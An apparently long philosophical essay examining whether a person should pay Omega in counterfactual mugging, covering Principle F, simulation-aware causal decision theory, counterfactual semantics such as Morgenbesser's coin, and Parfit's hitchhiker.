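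In another respect, Kment's rule demands less than Leong's, because it does not require a person to keep a known fact that their decision would causally affect. Such facts are rare, since we seldom know the results of a choice before making it. *Decision and foreknowledge* considers agents who do, because future events have somehow caused them to know about those events. Suppose someone learns from a reliable vision that they will be soaked this evening. Under a literal reading of Principle F, they must imagine being soaked even if they take an umbrella, and so may see no point in taking one. Kment's rule lets them imagine staying dry. The commenter who debated Leong made a related complaint, that Principle F does not distinguish facts that depend logically on the decision from facts that do not. In counterfactual mugging, the refuser knows that Omega's coin landed tails, and paying would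 not causally affect how it landed, so both rules keep tails in place.

### Knowing what one will do

Read literally, Principle F also covers what an agent knows about itself. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows that it always takes the larger amount. It can work out that it will take the $10. If this conclusion counts as a known fact, it must be true in every situation the agent imagines, including the one in which it takes the $5. That situation is contradictory, so the agent has no alternative to compare with taking the $10.

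In evidential decision theory (EDT), the same difficulty appears as division by zero. As *Embedded Agency* explains, the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it will not do A, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that, as a result, EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem unless the agent is already certain that it will take both boxes.

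*Embedded Agency* also describes an agent that makes the wrong choice because it knows its own code. The agent is a program that searches for proofs about what each option would bring. If it proves that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. P is the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing."

Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent will find a proof and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true only because the agent does not take the $10, and standard logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a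 proof of P and takes the $5.

Giving the agent a little doubt about its own behavior does not solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent can now consider going right, but only by imagining that it is damaged and that other bad things would happen to it too. An agent that goes left for that reason has not really compared the paths. Similarly, a person who was sure they would pay Omega only if they had gone mad would have to count madness among the consequences of paying.

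The argument against paying compares C(pay) with C(refuse). If the person already knows that they will refuse, Principle F read literally makes C(pay) impossible, so they can no longer say that paying would leave them $100 worse off. A refuser who wants to use the principle therefore has to restrict it.

Philosophers have debated a similar restriction under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers someone who prefers option *a* to option *b* and can also bet on which they will choose. They should be willing to pay up to $10 for a bet that returns $10 if they choose *a*, because they can buy the bet and then choose *a*. If we treat betting odds as degrees of belief, the person is certain to choose *a*, and *b* is no longer a real possibility for them. Every available option is then acceptable, so a principle for choosing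 among options rules nothing out. Levi concludes that people should not assign such probabilities to their own options while they are deciding what to do.

*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects this conclusion and suggests several uses for the probabilities Levi would forbid. But Liu and Price point out in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) that much of the disagreement is about words. The philosopher James Joyce presents himself as Levi's opponent, yet he holds that a rational agent who is still deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price compare this with being asked whether you believe it is raining. You answer by looking at the weather rather than by examining your own mind. Likewise, you find out what you are going to do by considering what to do. If Joyce is right, some of what an agent knows need not hold in every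 situation she imagines, which is an exception to Principle F as Leong worded it.

Leong had already proposed such an exception in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). When only one option is consistent with what an agent knows, asking what it should do is trivial, because it will do the only thing it can. To make the question useful, we erase some of the agent's knowledge and consider which options are consistent with what remains. In the choice between $5 and $10, we erase everything the agent knows about how it decides, except that it will take the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Every value of *p* then describes a possible agent, and the one with *p* = 0 gets the most money. Schwarz suggests a similar change to functional decision theory, in which its followers would imagine being the kind of agent who chooses differently, rather than imagine their own theory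 giving an answer it does not give.

It is not always clear how much to erase. Leong describes an agent that must first decide whether to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If it leaves the money, it then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000. If it takes both boxes, it then chooses between nothing and $10 million. An agent that forgets it prefers more money cannot tell what it would do at the second stage, so it cannot evaluate either first choice. Leong proposes comparing complete plans that cover all the choices, because the agent can then safely forget what kind of chooser it is. He describes the method as informal and leaves open exactly when it works.

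Erasing self-knowledge can also require erasing something the agent has seen. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, a player who sees the $1,000,000 can infer that they will leave the $1,000 behind. To treat their choice as open, Leong has them forget what is in the box as well. Counterfactual mugging doesn't require this second erasure. Omega asks payers and refusers alike for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, so the person can't infer from seeing tails which kind they are. They can forget how they make decisions and still remember how the coin landed, and paying still leaves them $100 worse off than refusing.

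## Does the person being asked really know that the coin landed tails?

Principle F covers only what the person knows, so the argument for refusing works only if they know that the coin landed tails. Some defenders of paying deny that the person knows this. If the coin lands heads, Omega must find out what the person would have done after tails. It could simulate the person in detail, tell the simulation that the coin landed tails, and watch whether it pays. If the simulation is good enough to have experiences, it sees exactly what the real person would see if the coin had really landed tails. Someone who hears Omega say "tails" may then be either the real person or a simulation whose answer decides whether the real person gets $10,000.

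People first applied this idea to Newcomb's problem. *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, was an early source in 2005. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, later applied the idea to counterfactual mugging.

### The calculation

Suppose Omega runs one simulation if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Before the toss, there is an even chance that a copy will see tails and an even chance that the real person will. Nobody else sees tails, so seeing it leaves a chance of 1/2 of being the copy. If the copy cares about the real person's money, paying is worth

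0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing.

This matches Nesov's figure, but the person now reaches it after seeing tails, and by CDT's own method. The copy's answer causes Omega's forecast, which causes the payment, so nothing has to act backwards in time. A commenter under the post argued that CDT can easily handle this kind of uncertainty. For example, someone may know from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and they can still weigh the effects of their actions.

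EDT also recommends paying here, since learning that one had paid would now be good news on balance. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, says that decision theories generally become "more updateless" when the agent doesn't know which situation it is in.

Being unsure about the coin isn't enough to make a CDT agent pay, though. Another commenter imagined that Omega makes its forecast without creating a conscious copy, but that a friend, Bill, creates one whenever the coin lands heads. Bill's copy also hears "tails", so the person again has a 1/2 chance of being a copy. But Omega ignores what Bill's copy does, so paying as the copy causes nothing, and the expected value of paying under CDT is 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50. An EDT agent would still pay, because Omega's forecast is perfect and a copy that pays can infer that the original is getting the $10,000.

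### What the calculation assumes

The calculation depends on how Omega predicts, on how the person divides their credence, and on what the copy wants.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, because a person could defeat the forecast by choosing with any brain process that Omega could not follow. But the first commenter under Aaronson's post doubted that prediction requires a complete emulation, and in some simple cases it doesn't. If a function does a million steps of pointless arithmetic and then returns 42 regardless of the result, a programmer can tell what it will return by reading it, without running it. Similarly, Omega might prove that a person's way of deciding leads to refusal, which would be easy if the person turns down every request for money on principle. Omega must be able to follow whatever process a person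 uses, but it need not re-create the whole person each time.

If Omega predicts by proving what the person would do, nobody sees tails unless the coin landed tails. The person then knows how it landed, and paying is worth −$100 under CDT. The same is true if Omega predicts from resemblance, for example by watching how the person's twin answered a similar request last year, because the person knows they are not the twin.

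Suppose a person is unsure of Omega's method, and let *m* be the probability they assign to Omega using a conscious simulation when the coin lands heads. Their chance of being the simulated copy is then *m*/(1 + *m*), and paying is better than refusing whenever *m* is above 1%. The simulation argument is therefore hard to ignore in practice, but it does not apply to someone who is certain that Omega works by proof.

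The figure of 1/2 also depends on the rule for assigning credence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers two well-known rules. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person weights the probability of each possibility by the number of observers in their position it would contain, which gives 1/2. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person reasons as if they were a random member of some class of observers in their world. Suppose that class contains everyone in the story. If the coin landed heads, there are two observers, the copy who sees tails and the original who does not, so a random one has a 1/2 chance of seeing tails. If it landed tails, the only observer is certain to see tails. Someone who sees tails therefore has a 1/3 chance of being the copy.

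With $10,000 at stake, paying is better under both rules. If Omega offered only $150 on heads, however, paying would be worth $25 with a credence of 1/2 in heads and about −$17 with a credence of 1/3. Before the toss, being a payer would be worth $25 on average, so under the second rule CDT would recommend against the better policy.

Finally, the copy has to care about the original's money. A copy that cares only about what it receives gets nothing either way, since Omega presumably ends the simulation once it has an answer. Paying then has an expected value of −$50, from the half chance of being real and losing $100. If the copy also minds losing simulated dollars, the expected value is −$100. The student who wrote the post admitted that this assumption might be where the theory fails, but thought a designer would want to build this concern into an agent. That may be so, but it does not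 answer Leong's question of why anyone must care about other selves, even real ones.

### When CDT endorses the policy that is best in advance

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this approach extends beyond particular puzzles. "Ex ante" means judged in advance, and "anthropics" is the study of what to believe about one's own place in the world.

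In their framework, an agent adopts a policy π₀, which may involve chance, such as paying with probability 0.7. Other parts of the world, the "dependants", have policies that depend on π₀. Dependant *j* has the policy π*ⱼ* = F*ⱼ*(π₀), where F*ⱼ* is a function. The best policy in advance is the one with the highest E[u | π₀], the expected utility given that the agent has that policy. A policy is "ratifiable" for CDT if an agent who expects to follow it and has particular credences about its own location cannot find an action with better effects.

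For credences, they start from a rule called Generalised Thirding, another name for the Self-Indication Assumption. The credence in being at a decision point *s* is the expected number of times *s* occurs, divided by the expected number of times all decision points occur. Earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that if every dependant is an exact copy, any policy that is best in advance is ratifiable under this rule. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of dependence:

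- Sometimes one can model a dependant exactly, as something that runs *N* independent simulations of the agent and applies a fixed rule to their actions. This is possible if and only if F*ⱼ* is a polynomial of degree at most *N* that one can write without negative coefficients. If every dependant is like this, every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable.
- If the functions are merely continuous, one can approximate them ever more closely by simulations. Some sequence of policies, each ratifiable in its approximate problem, then converges to the set of policies that are best in advance in the original problem.
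- If the functions are differentiable, there are suitable credences for the original problem itself, and every policy that is best in advance is again ratifiable. One way to construct these credences, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", does not model the dependants as simulators at all. It gives more weight to dependants whose policies respond more strongly to the agent's.

In the exact and differentiable cases, the ratifiable policies are precisely those for which

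∂E[u | π₀] / ∂π₀(*a*) ≤ 0 for every action *a*.

In words, a small shift in the policy towards any one action does not raise expected utility to first order. The results also assume that the decision process ends with probability 1, and that the agent and its dependants randomise independently each time they act. If the agent can make several observations, one applies the test to each in turn, holding fixed what the agent does after the others.

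Counterfactual mugging is an easy case. If the person pays with probability *p*, so does Omega's single simulation, and the expected gain is $4,950 × *p*. The gain rises with *p*, so the only ratifiable policy is to always pay.

CDT may also endorse bad policies in other problems. In one commenter's variant, Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations instead of one. Being a payer now loses 50 cents on average. But a person who sees tails has a 2/3 chance of being a copy, and if each copy's answer is worth $100, paying seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. Someone replied that two copies cannot each secure the same $100 alone. That is right, but part of the problem remains if Omega pays only when both copies pay. Refusing is then ratifiable, because a copy that expects the other to refuse has no reason to pay. But paying is also ratifiable,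 even though it is the worse policy, because a copy that expects the other to pay can secure the whole $100.

Cooper and colleagues give a more extreme example, a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, three policies are ratifiable for Dorothea: never cooperating, cooperating with a probability of about 36%, and cooperating with a probability of about 88%. The 88% policy is the best available, and the 36% policy is the worst. The theorems guarantee only that a CDT agent can settle on the best policy.

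### Where no credences will do

The method can fail completely when a dependence function jumps. In the paper's example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink. An agent who expects to follow this policy reasons that if it is the real agent, the wine is safe and it should drink. If it is part of the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink. Drinking therefore looks better, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

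This holds for any credences that meet two conditions. First, the agent must not believe it could be in a situation that has zero probability of arising. Second, if an exact copy of the agent has a positive probability of existing, the agent must give some credence to being that copy, and must think that choosing an action makes the copy more likely to choose the same action.

It also matters whether the agent and its simulated copy can randomise independently. In another example, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box the copy did not take. If the copy took neither, the predictor picks a box at random. If the agent and the copy cannot randomise independently, the best policy is to take neither box. But CDT will favour taking a box as long as the agent gives some credence to being real and thinks that, if it is real, its choice determines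 only what the real agent does.

These failures do not affect counterfactual mugging, where the function is smooth and Omega needs only one simulation. A more relevant difficulty is that the credences are not unique, because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, one can always add a simulation and ignore its result. If Omega runs two copies and uses the answer of one chosen at random, the chance of being a copy rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but each copy's answer has half the expected effect, and paying still has the higher expected value. The number of simulations is a fact about the world if Omega really runs them, but if it runs none, no fact determines which number to use.

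Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if Omega simulates nobody, because it may matter only that the prediction matches what the agent does. They also let an agent give credence to being something whose observations differ from its own. Otherwise, twins who reason alike but wear different-coloured shoes could each tell which twin they were, and CDT might then reject the best policy. These choices make the theory more general, but they make its credences less like ordinary doubt. If a twin can look at her shoes and still assigns a probability to being her sister, that probability helps her choose well, but it does not show that she doesn't know who she is.

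### Could a copy tell that it was a copy?

In the discussion where Leong stated Principle F, a commenter asked how Omega would construct the case that did not happen. Suppose the laws of physics make the coin land heads. To show a copy of the person the coin landing tails, Omega has to change the starting conditions, change the laws, or break them, perhaps by giving the coin extra spin from nowhere. A person who watched closely and knew that Omega always broke the laws in this way could pay only when the coin behaved strangely. They would receive $10,000 on heads and lose nothing on tails, for an average of $5,000. The commenter added that a person who cannot tell a real toss from a constructed one should pay. Someone else replied that we can assume Omega tosses the coin out of sight.

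Hiding the toss removes this clue. A more general answer is that someone who watches for strange spins would pay as a copy and refuse in reality, so Omega's forecast would be wrong. Treutlein says that simulations used for prediction would not serve their purpose if we knew whether we were in one. So if a perfect Omega relies on a simulation, the copy cannot have any evidence that would lead it to answer differently from the real person.

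Omega's honesty creates a harder problem for the simulation reply. If the coin lands heads, Omega falsely tells the copy that it landed tails. If Omega's honesty extends to everyone who can hear it, then anyone who hears "tails" can be sure that the coin landed tails. Omega could avoid lying by saying, "Either the coin landed tails, or you are a simulation I am using to predict someone." But a person who hears only this does not know how the coin landed, and the refuser's argument was never meant to apply to them. Omega could also avoid lying by working out what the person *would* say without creating anyone who could be deceived, but then the person could not be a copy.

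So the simulation reply changes the problem. Under that reply, someone who met a being like Omega and did not know how it made predictions would have a good reason to pay. A refuser can accept that reason and keep Principle F, because that person does not know that the coin landed tails. In the case Nesov described, the person does know, so the objection to paying is as strong as before.

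## Which facts do we normally keep when we suppose something false?

If the person does know that the coin landed tails, the dispute is about whether they must keep that fact fixed when they imagine paying. In 1947, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general question of which truths we may keep when we suppose something false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses an unstruck match to show why it is hard to say which facts we keep. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only because we assume that the match is dry, that oxygen is present, and so on. We cannot keep every fact, or even every fact logically consistent with striking the match, because one such fact is that the match is not lit. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. The obvious definition of a cotenable fact is one that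 would still hold if the match were struck, but this is circular because it uses a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals.

Most theorists now think the answer depends partly on context. Quine imagined Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's brutality may say he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his choice of weapons may say he would have used catapults. Neither is mistaken, because they keep different facts about Caesar.

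We cannot always keep everything we know when we suppose something false. We know that somebody killed Kennedy, so we accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." But we reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", and to reject it we have to give up the known fact that somebody killed him. Principle F is consistent with this example only because it is limited to what a person knows before deciding, and Oswald could not have known the result before he acted.

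Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, makes a similar distinction. When we reason from a false supposition, "not just anything we know may be used", because some of what we know would not be true if the supposition were. If we suppose that the present is different, we ordinarily rely on whatever we know about the past, but not on everything we know about the future. By this standard, Principle F is too broad as a general rule, but applying it to Omega's coin is normal, because the coin landed before Omega asked for the money.

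Lewis allows exceptions. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so we could also argue that if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this "back-tracking" and thinks that special contexts can make it acceptable. Even back-tracking would not bring heads into the decision about Omega. If a refuser were to pay, he might have to have been a more generous person, but the coin would still have landed tails, because Omega asks for money only after tails.

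### Morgenbesser's coin

The harder cases concern facts that come after the supposed change. The best known comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. *Morgenbesser's Coin and Counterfactuals with True Components* (Walters, 2009) discusses a version in which I toss a coin whose result is pure chance. While it is in the air, I offer you good odds on heads. You decline, and it lands heads. Most people agree that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. They keep the result of the toss, even though the coin landed after you declined the bet.

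We do not keep every later fact. Walters contrasts the coin with an example from Pavel Tichý. Fred always takes his hat when it rains, and takes it half the time when the weather is fine. Today it is raining and he has his hat. It seems false that he would have taken it if the weather had been fine, since he might have left it at home.

The usual explanation is that the rain affects whether Fred takes his hat, while your bet does not affect the coin. On this view, we keep a relevant fact if and only if it is causally independent of what we are supposing. Loewenstein calls this general rule the causal independence thesis in *Morgenbesser's Coin*.

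Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, shows how the rule works in a small causal model with $1 at stake. Let B be 1 if you bet on heads and 0 if you do not. Let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W be your winnings in dollars. What actually happened is

B = 0, H = 1, W = B × H = 0.

We suppose that you bet by setting B to 1 and recalculating whatever depends on it. H doesn't depend on B in the model, so H stays at 1. W becomes 1 × 1 = 1, which means you would have won a dollar.

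This answer is hard to get without causal information. Lewis judged such statements by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the supposition is true, and he admitted that he did not know why a match in the coin's result should matter here when similar matches seem not to matter elsewhere. Loewenstein illustrates the difficulty with a bettor, Lucky, who bets on tails and loses. If we suppose that Lucky bet on heads instead, we can keep the fact that the coin landed heads or the fact that he lost, but not both, and we cannot tell from similarity alone which fact is more important.

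Loewenstein doubts that the popular verdict is true. Suppose we go back to just before Lucky bets, change his bet, and let events run forward again. The toss is pure chance, so the coin could land either way, even though the bet has no influence on it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed had argued that if one event makes no difference to another, the second would still have happened without the first. Loewenstein replies that this principle is safe to assume in a deterministic world but not where chance is involved. The principle may seem obvious only because chance usually plays a small part in what we see. For example, if a basketball player's shot has a 99.9% chance of going in and does go in, we can be almost sure that it would also have gone in if some irrelevant detail had been different.

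Loewenstein also argues that the causal rule gives the wrong answer in another case. Susan presses the button that starts a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. If Lucky had pressed it instead, the coin surely might have landed tails. But the chance of heads is one half whoever presses the button, so who presses it seems to have no causal bearing on how the coin lands. Under the rule, we would then keep heads.

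The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's version of the rule avoids this result. It keeps a later fact only if that fact comes about through the same chain of causes as it actually did. If Lucky had pressed the button, the chain would have been different, so we would not keep the fact that the coin landed heads. Loewenstein finds this ad hoc, because no chain of causes explains why the coin landed heads and not tails. Someone who thinks Susan's press caused the coin to land as it did will find Bennett's distinction more natural, because Lucky's press would have started a different toss.

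Walters accepts the popular verdict but rejects the "only" in the rule. If you had bet, the coin would still have landed heads, and I would still have tossed it, since it was already in the air. So if you had bet and I had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads. But tossing a coin is causally relevant to how it lands, so we have kept a fact, that the coin landed heads, which is not causally independent of what we supposed.

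Walters also argues that whenever A and C are both true, "if A were true, C would be true" is also true. This is close to Sjölander's assumption that setting something to its actual value changes nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example that supports Walters's principle. A friend tells you that you would win if you bet on heads. You bet, the coin lands heads, and your friend can fairly claim to have been right. But the principle also implies that because a coin was tossed and landed heads, it would have landed heads if tossed, which sounds much less convincing.

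These disputes make little difference to Omega's coin, because it lands before the person chooses. If we go back to just before the choice and let events run forward, as Loewenstein suggests, the coin has already landed tails. Someone can therefore reject the popular verdict about Morgenbesser's coin and still treat Omega's coin as having landed tails when deciding whether to pay.

### Known facts and independent facts

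The causal rule, like Kment's rule for decisions, has us keep a fact if the choice doesn't affect it, while Principle F has us keep a fact if the person knows it.

| | The choice does not affect the fact | The choice affects the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Known before choosing | Both rules keep it | Only Principle F keeps it |
| Not known before choosing | Only the causal rule keeps it | Neither rule keeps it |

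Omega's coin belongs in the top left. If a person's choice can't causally affect anything they know, the two rules agree about all the known facts, which may be why Principle F seems so natural.

Morgenbesser's coin belongs in the bottom left while you are deciding whether to bet. You do not know how it will land, but under the causal rule it lands the same way whether you bet or not. If you would win $12 or lose $10, betting is worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $10 = $1. Principle F does not require this calculation, because it allows you to imagine that the coin will land tails if you bet and heads if you do not.

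Principle F runs into problems in the top right, as it did with the person who foresaw being soaked. Everyday cases are easier for a refuser to handle. If you have set an alarm for seven, you know it will ring, but only because you assume you will leave it on, and a refuser already has to set aside knowledge of their own choices. A refuser can't give that answer when the knowledge comes from another source, such as a vision or a reliable prediction.

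### Why probabilities cannot decide

We can't work out which facts to keep from probabilities alone, without considering causes. Nisan gives a simple example in the LessWrong post *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*. You guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails?

A is your guess and C is the coin's result, with heads written as 0 and tails as 1. A XOR C, where XOR stands for "exclusive or", is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. You guessed heads and the coin landed tails, so A = 0, C = 1 and A XOR C = 1. If we change A to 1 and keep C, the coin still lands tails and your new guess is right. If we instead keep A XOR C, we keep the fact that you guessed wrong, so C has to become 0 and the coin would have landed heads if you had guessed tails.

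The answer is silly, but the probabilities do not rule it out. If the coin is fair and independent of your guess, C and A XOR C are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever you guess. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, and the probabilities of their combinations give no reason to keep C rather than A XOR C. A biased coin would break this symmetry. If it landed heads 60% of the time, a guess of heads would be wrong 40% of the time and a guess of tails 60% of the time, so whether you were wrong would depend on your guess. Nisan gives more general definitions for other distributions.

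Nisan calls a concept of counterfactuals "thin" if it allows both answers and "thick" if it picks one out as better. A causal model provides a thick concept, because it tells us that guessing does not move the coin. (As a commenter pointed out, saying "tails" aloud might disturb a coin in the air very slightly, but that is an ordinary question of physics.)

We have no such model for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the answers to calculations we have not done. Nisan wrote that the best available method, logical induction, provides only a joint distribution, and that nobody had yet formalised a thick concept for logical facts. One commenter suggested keeping whichever statement is simpler, but noted that what counts as simple may be arbitrary. For example, if B is A XOR C, then treating B as basic makes C the complicated one, A XOR B.

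The same choice of which fact to keep arises in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist keeps the prediction fixed, while someone who takes only the opaque box keeps the match between the prediction and the player's choice. Principle F allows either when the predictor can make mistakes. But if the player knows that the predictor is infallible, the match is a known fact, and Principle F read literally requires them to keep it. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000. So in this case Principle F supports taking only the opaque box, which causal decision theory rejects, even though it also supports refusing to pay Omega, which causal decision theory recommends.

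### If the past and the laws settle everything

Even keeping the past is harder than it looks. In a deterministic world, the complete state of the universe at an early time and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens later. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, states the resulting puzzle using someone who does not blink at a certain moment. Three claims seem plausible:

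1. If the person had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
2. If the person had blinked, the laws of nature would still have held.
3. If several things would have been true had the person blinked, then so would anything that follows from them.

But the distant past and the laws together imply that the person does not blink, so if they had blinked, they would not have blinked. Likewise, if someone refuses to pay Omega, we cannot consistently imagine them paying while keeping the whole past and all the laws.

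This is a more serious problem for the causal rule than for Principle F. Our choices do not seem to affect the distant past or the laws, so under the causal rule we keep both, whether or not we know them in detail. Under Principle F we keep only what the person knows, and nobody who meets Omega knows the exact position of every particle. What they do know is compatible with either answer.

Lewis gives up the second claim. On his view, if the person had blinked, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before, when a tiny violation of the actual laws, such as a few extra neurons firing, would have led to the blink. Dorr instead gives up the first claim, so the laws would have held but the past would have been very slightly different all the way back. Lewis worried that small differences would soon grow into large ones. Dorr replies that, in our best deterministic theories, we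 can keep a difference as small as we like for as long as we like by making the initial difference small enough. Once it does grow, almost anything can follow. For example, for each number on a roulette wheel, there is a possible history that closely matches ours until the wheel is spun and in which the ball lands on that number. Similarly, a refuser could have paid without any visible difference in earlier events, including how the coin landed.

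Gallow objects that both solutions make CDT recommend the wrong choice. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no violation and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no violation and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take *a*. But on Lewis's view, if you take *a*, you get $10, but if you had taken *b*, there would have been a violation and you would have had $11. If you take *b*, you get $1, but if you had taken *a*, there would have been a violation and you would have had nothing. Either way, *b* seems $1 better. A similar bet on the exact initial state of the universe raises a similar problem for Dorr's solution.

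Gallow therefore keeps the first two claims and rejects the third. If you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held, and the initial state would still have been the same, but it does not follow that *both* would have been the case. This is because Gallow lets a causal model include a set of variables only if every combination of their values is possible. The laws and the initial state together fix your choice, so a model can include your choice with either of them but not with both. CDT then recommends *a* in both bets.

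The theory gives no answer if the bet is on the laws and the initial state together. Suppose you know exactly what the initial state was, and *a* pays $10 and *b* pays $1 if that was the initial state and nothing violates the laws. Otherwise, *a* pays nothing and *b* pays $11. Gallow thinks it is unclear what you should do. Under Principle F, you keep both known facts, the initial state and the laws, and compare $10 with $1, so you take *a*. But those two facts are compatible with your taking only one of the bets. When you imagine taking the other, you are imagining something impossible (a counterpossible), and you can't tell which bet that is until you have worked out what you will do.

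## Can a known fact depend on the decision still to be made?

Nobody knows the exact initial state of the universe, but a person can easily know a fact that rules out one of their options. This can happen when someone has predicted their choice and acted on the prediction. The commenter who debated Leong thought Principle F goes wrong in such cases because it treats facts that depend logically on the decision the same way as facts that don't.

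### Parfit's hitchhiker

The commenter's example was Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver takes a stranded traveller to town only after predicting that the traveller will pay on arrival. Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) sets the value of rescue to the traveller at 1,000 and the cost of paying at 1. Suppose the driver's predictions are perfect, and the traveller is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

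A traveller who follows Principle F knows they are in town and keeps this fact in both counterfactuals. Paying is then worth 999 and refusing 1,000, so the traveller refuses. But a driver who predicts perfectly leaves people who reason like this in the desert.

| | Pays in town | Refuses in town |
|---|---|---|
| Value if "I am in town" stays fixed | 999 | 1,000 |
| What a traveller of this kind really gets | 999 | 0 |

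No traveller ever gets the 1,000. The driver works out what the traveller's decision procedure returns when the traveller is in town and owes money, and offers a ride only if the answer is "pay". To reach town and then refuse, a traveller would need a procedure that returned "pay" in the driver's calculation and "refuse" in town, given the same input, so "rescued and refusing" is a counterpossible.

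The coin can land tails and the person can refuse to pay without contradiction. Omega asks for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it has forecast, so it still asks even if the person's procedure yields "refuse" everywhere it occurs.

In one sense, one of a person's options is always impossible, since a procedure that in fact yields "pay" could not have yielded "refuse". But a person can set aside what they know about their own procedure, as Leong recommends, and ask what happens to the different people who might be in their position. Some of these possible people pay Omega after seeing tails and others refuse, but no possible person gets a ride from a driver who predicts perfectly and then refuses to pay.

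This is a problem for Principle F even on its own terms. The traveller knows both that they are in town and that the driver never makes a mistake, but they cannot keep both facts and imagine refusing. To get the figure of 1,000 for refusing, they have to drop the driver's accuracy, which they know just as well as their location. If they instead keep the driver's accuracy and let the rescue vary, refusing is worth 0, which is what refusers get.

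The argument is weaker if the driver can be wrong. With the 99% accurate driver that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a refuser can still be rescued, though rarely. Before the ride, being a payer is worth 0.99 × 999, or about 989, and being a refuser is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. But a refuser who has reached town can make the same argument as someone who refuses to pay Omega, that among the people who actually face this choice, those who refuse end up better off. This argument fails against a perfect driver because no refuser would reach town.

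Another LessWrong commenter thinks it is a mistake to talk about logical consequences at all. The commenter argues that actions have only causal consequences, and that although we may be able to change which algorithm our brain runs, we cannot change what an algorithm outputs. That last point is true, but the traveller does not have to change an output. They do not yet know what their own procedure will output, and they find out by deciding. A driver who predicts perfectly has already found the same answer, whatever it turns out to be.

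### Forgetting what depends on the choice

If we want to let the rescue vary, we need a rule for which known facts to stop holding fixed. Hebbar gets one by examining what it means to intervene on a choice.

The problem can be drawn as a diagram in which one arrow runs from "Does my algorithm pay?" to the driver's forecast, and another runs from the forecast to "I am in town". Everything reachable by following arrows from the choice is downstream of it. The arrows stand for logical dependence as well as the physical influence shown in an ordinary causal diagram.

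Hebbar points out that there are two ways to define what it means in CDT to set a choice to a particular value:

- Cut the arrows into the choice, then condition on the choice having that value.
- Cut the arrows into the choice, forget the observed values of everything downstream of it, then condition on the choice having that value.

For physical causation, it makes no difference whether we forget the observed facts that are downstream of the choice. The effects of a choice come after it, so a person who cannot see the future has not observed them and has nothing to forget. For logical dependence, forgetting matters a great deal, because the traveller has already observed "I am in town", which is downstream of the choice. If we set the choice to "refuse" without forgetting this, the traveller is still in town with 1,000. If we do forget it, we work out the downstream facts afresh. When the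 procedure yields "refuse", the driver forecasts a refusal and drives on, and the traveller gets 0. When it yields "pay", the traveller gets 999.

One could also leave the incoming arrows alone. In the smoking example, cutting them is what stops the decision to smoke from counting as evidence of the lesion. So there are two yes-or-no questions and four possible rules, which treat the driver as follows if the traveller made no earlier commitment:

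| | Keep observed facts downstream | Forget observed facts downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the choice | Option 1: refuses | Option 2: pays |
| Leave the arrows in place | Option 3 (ordinary EDT): refuses | Option 4: pays |

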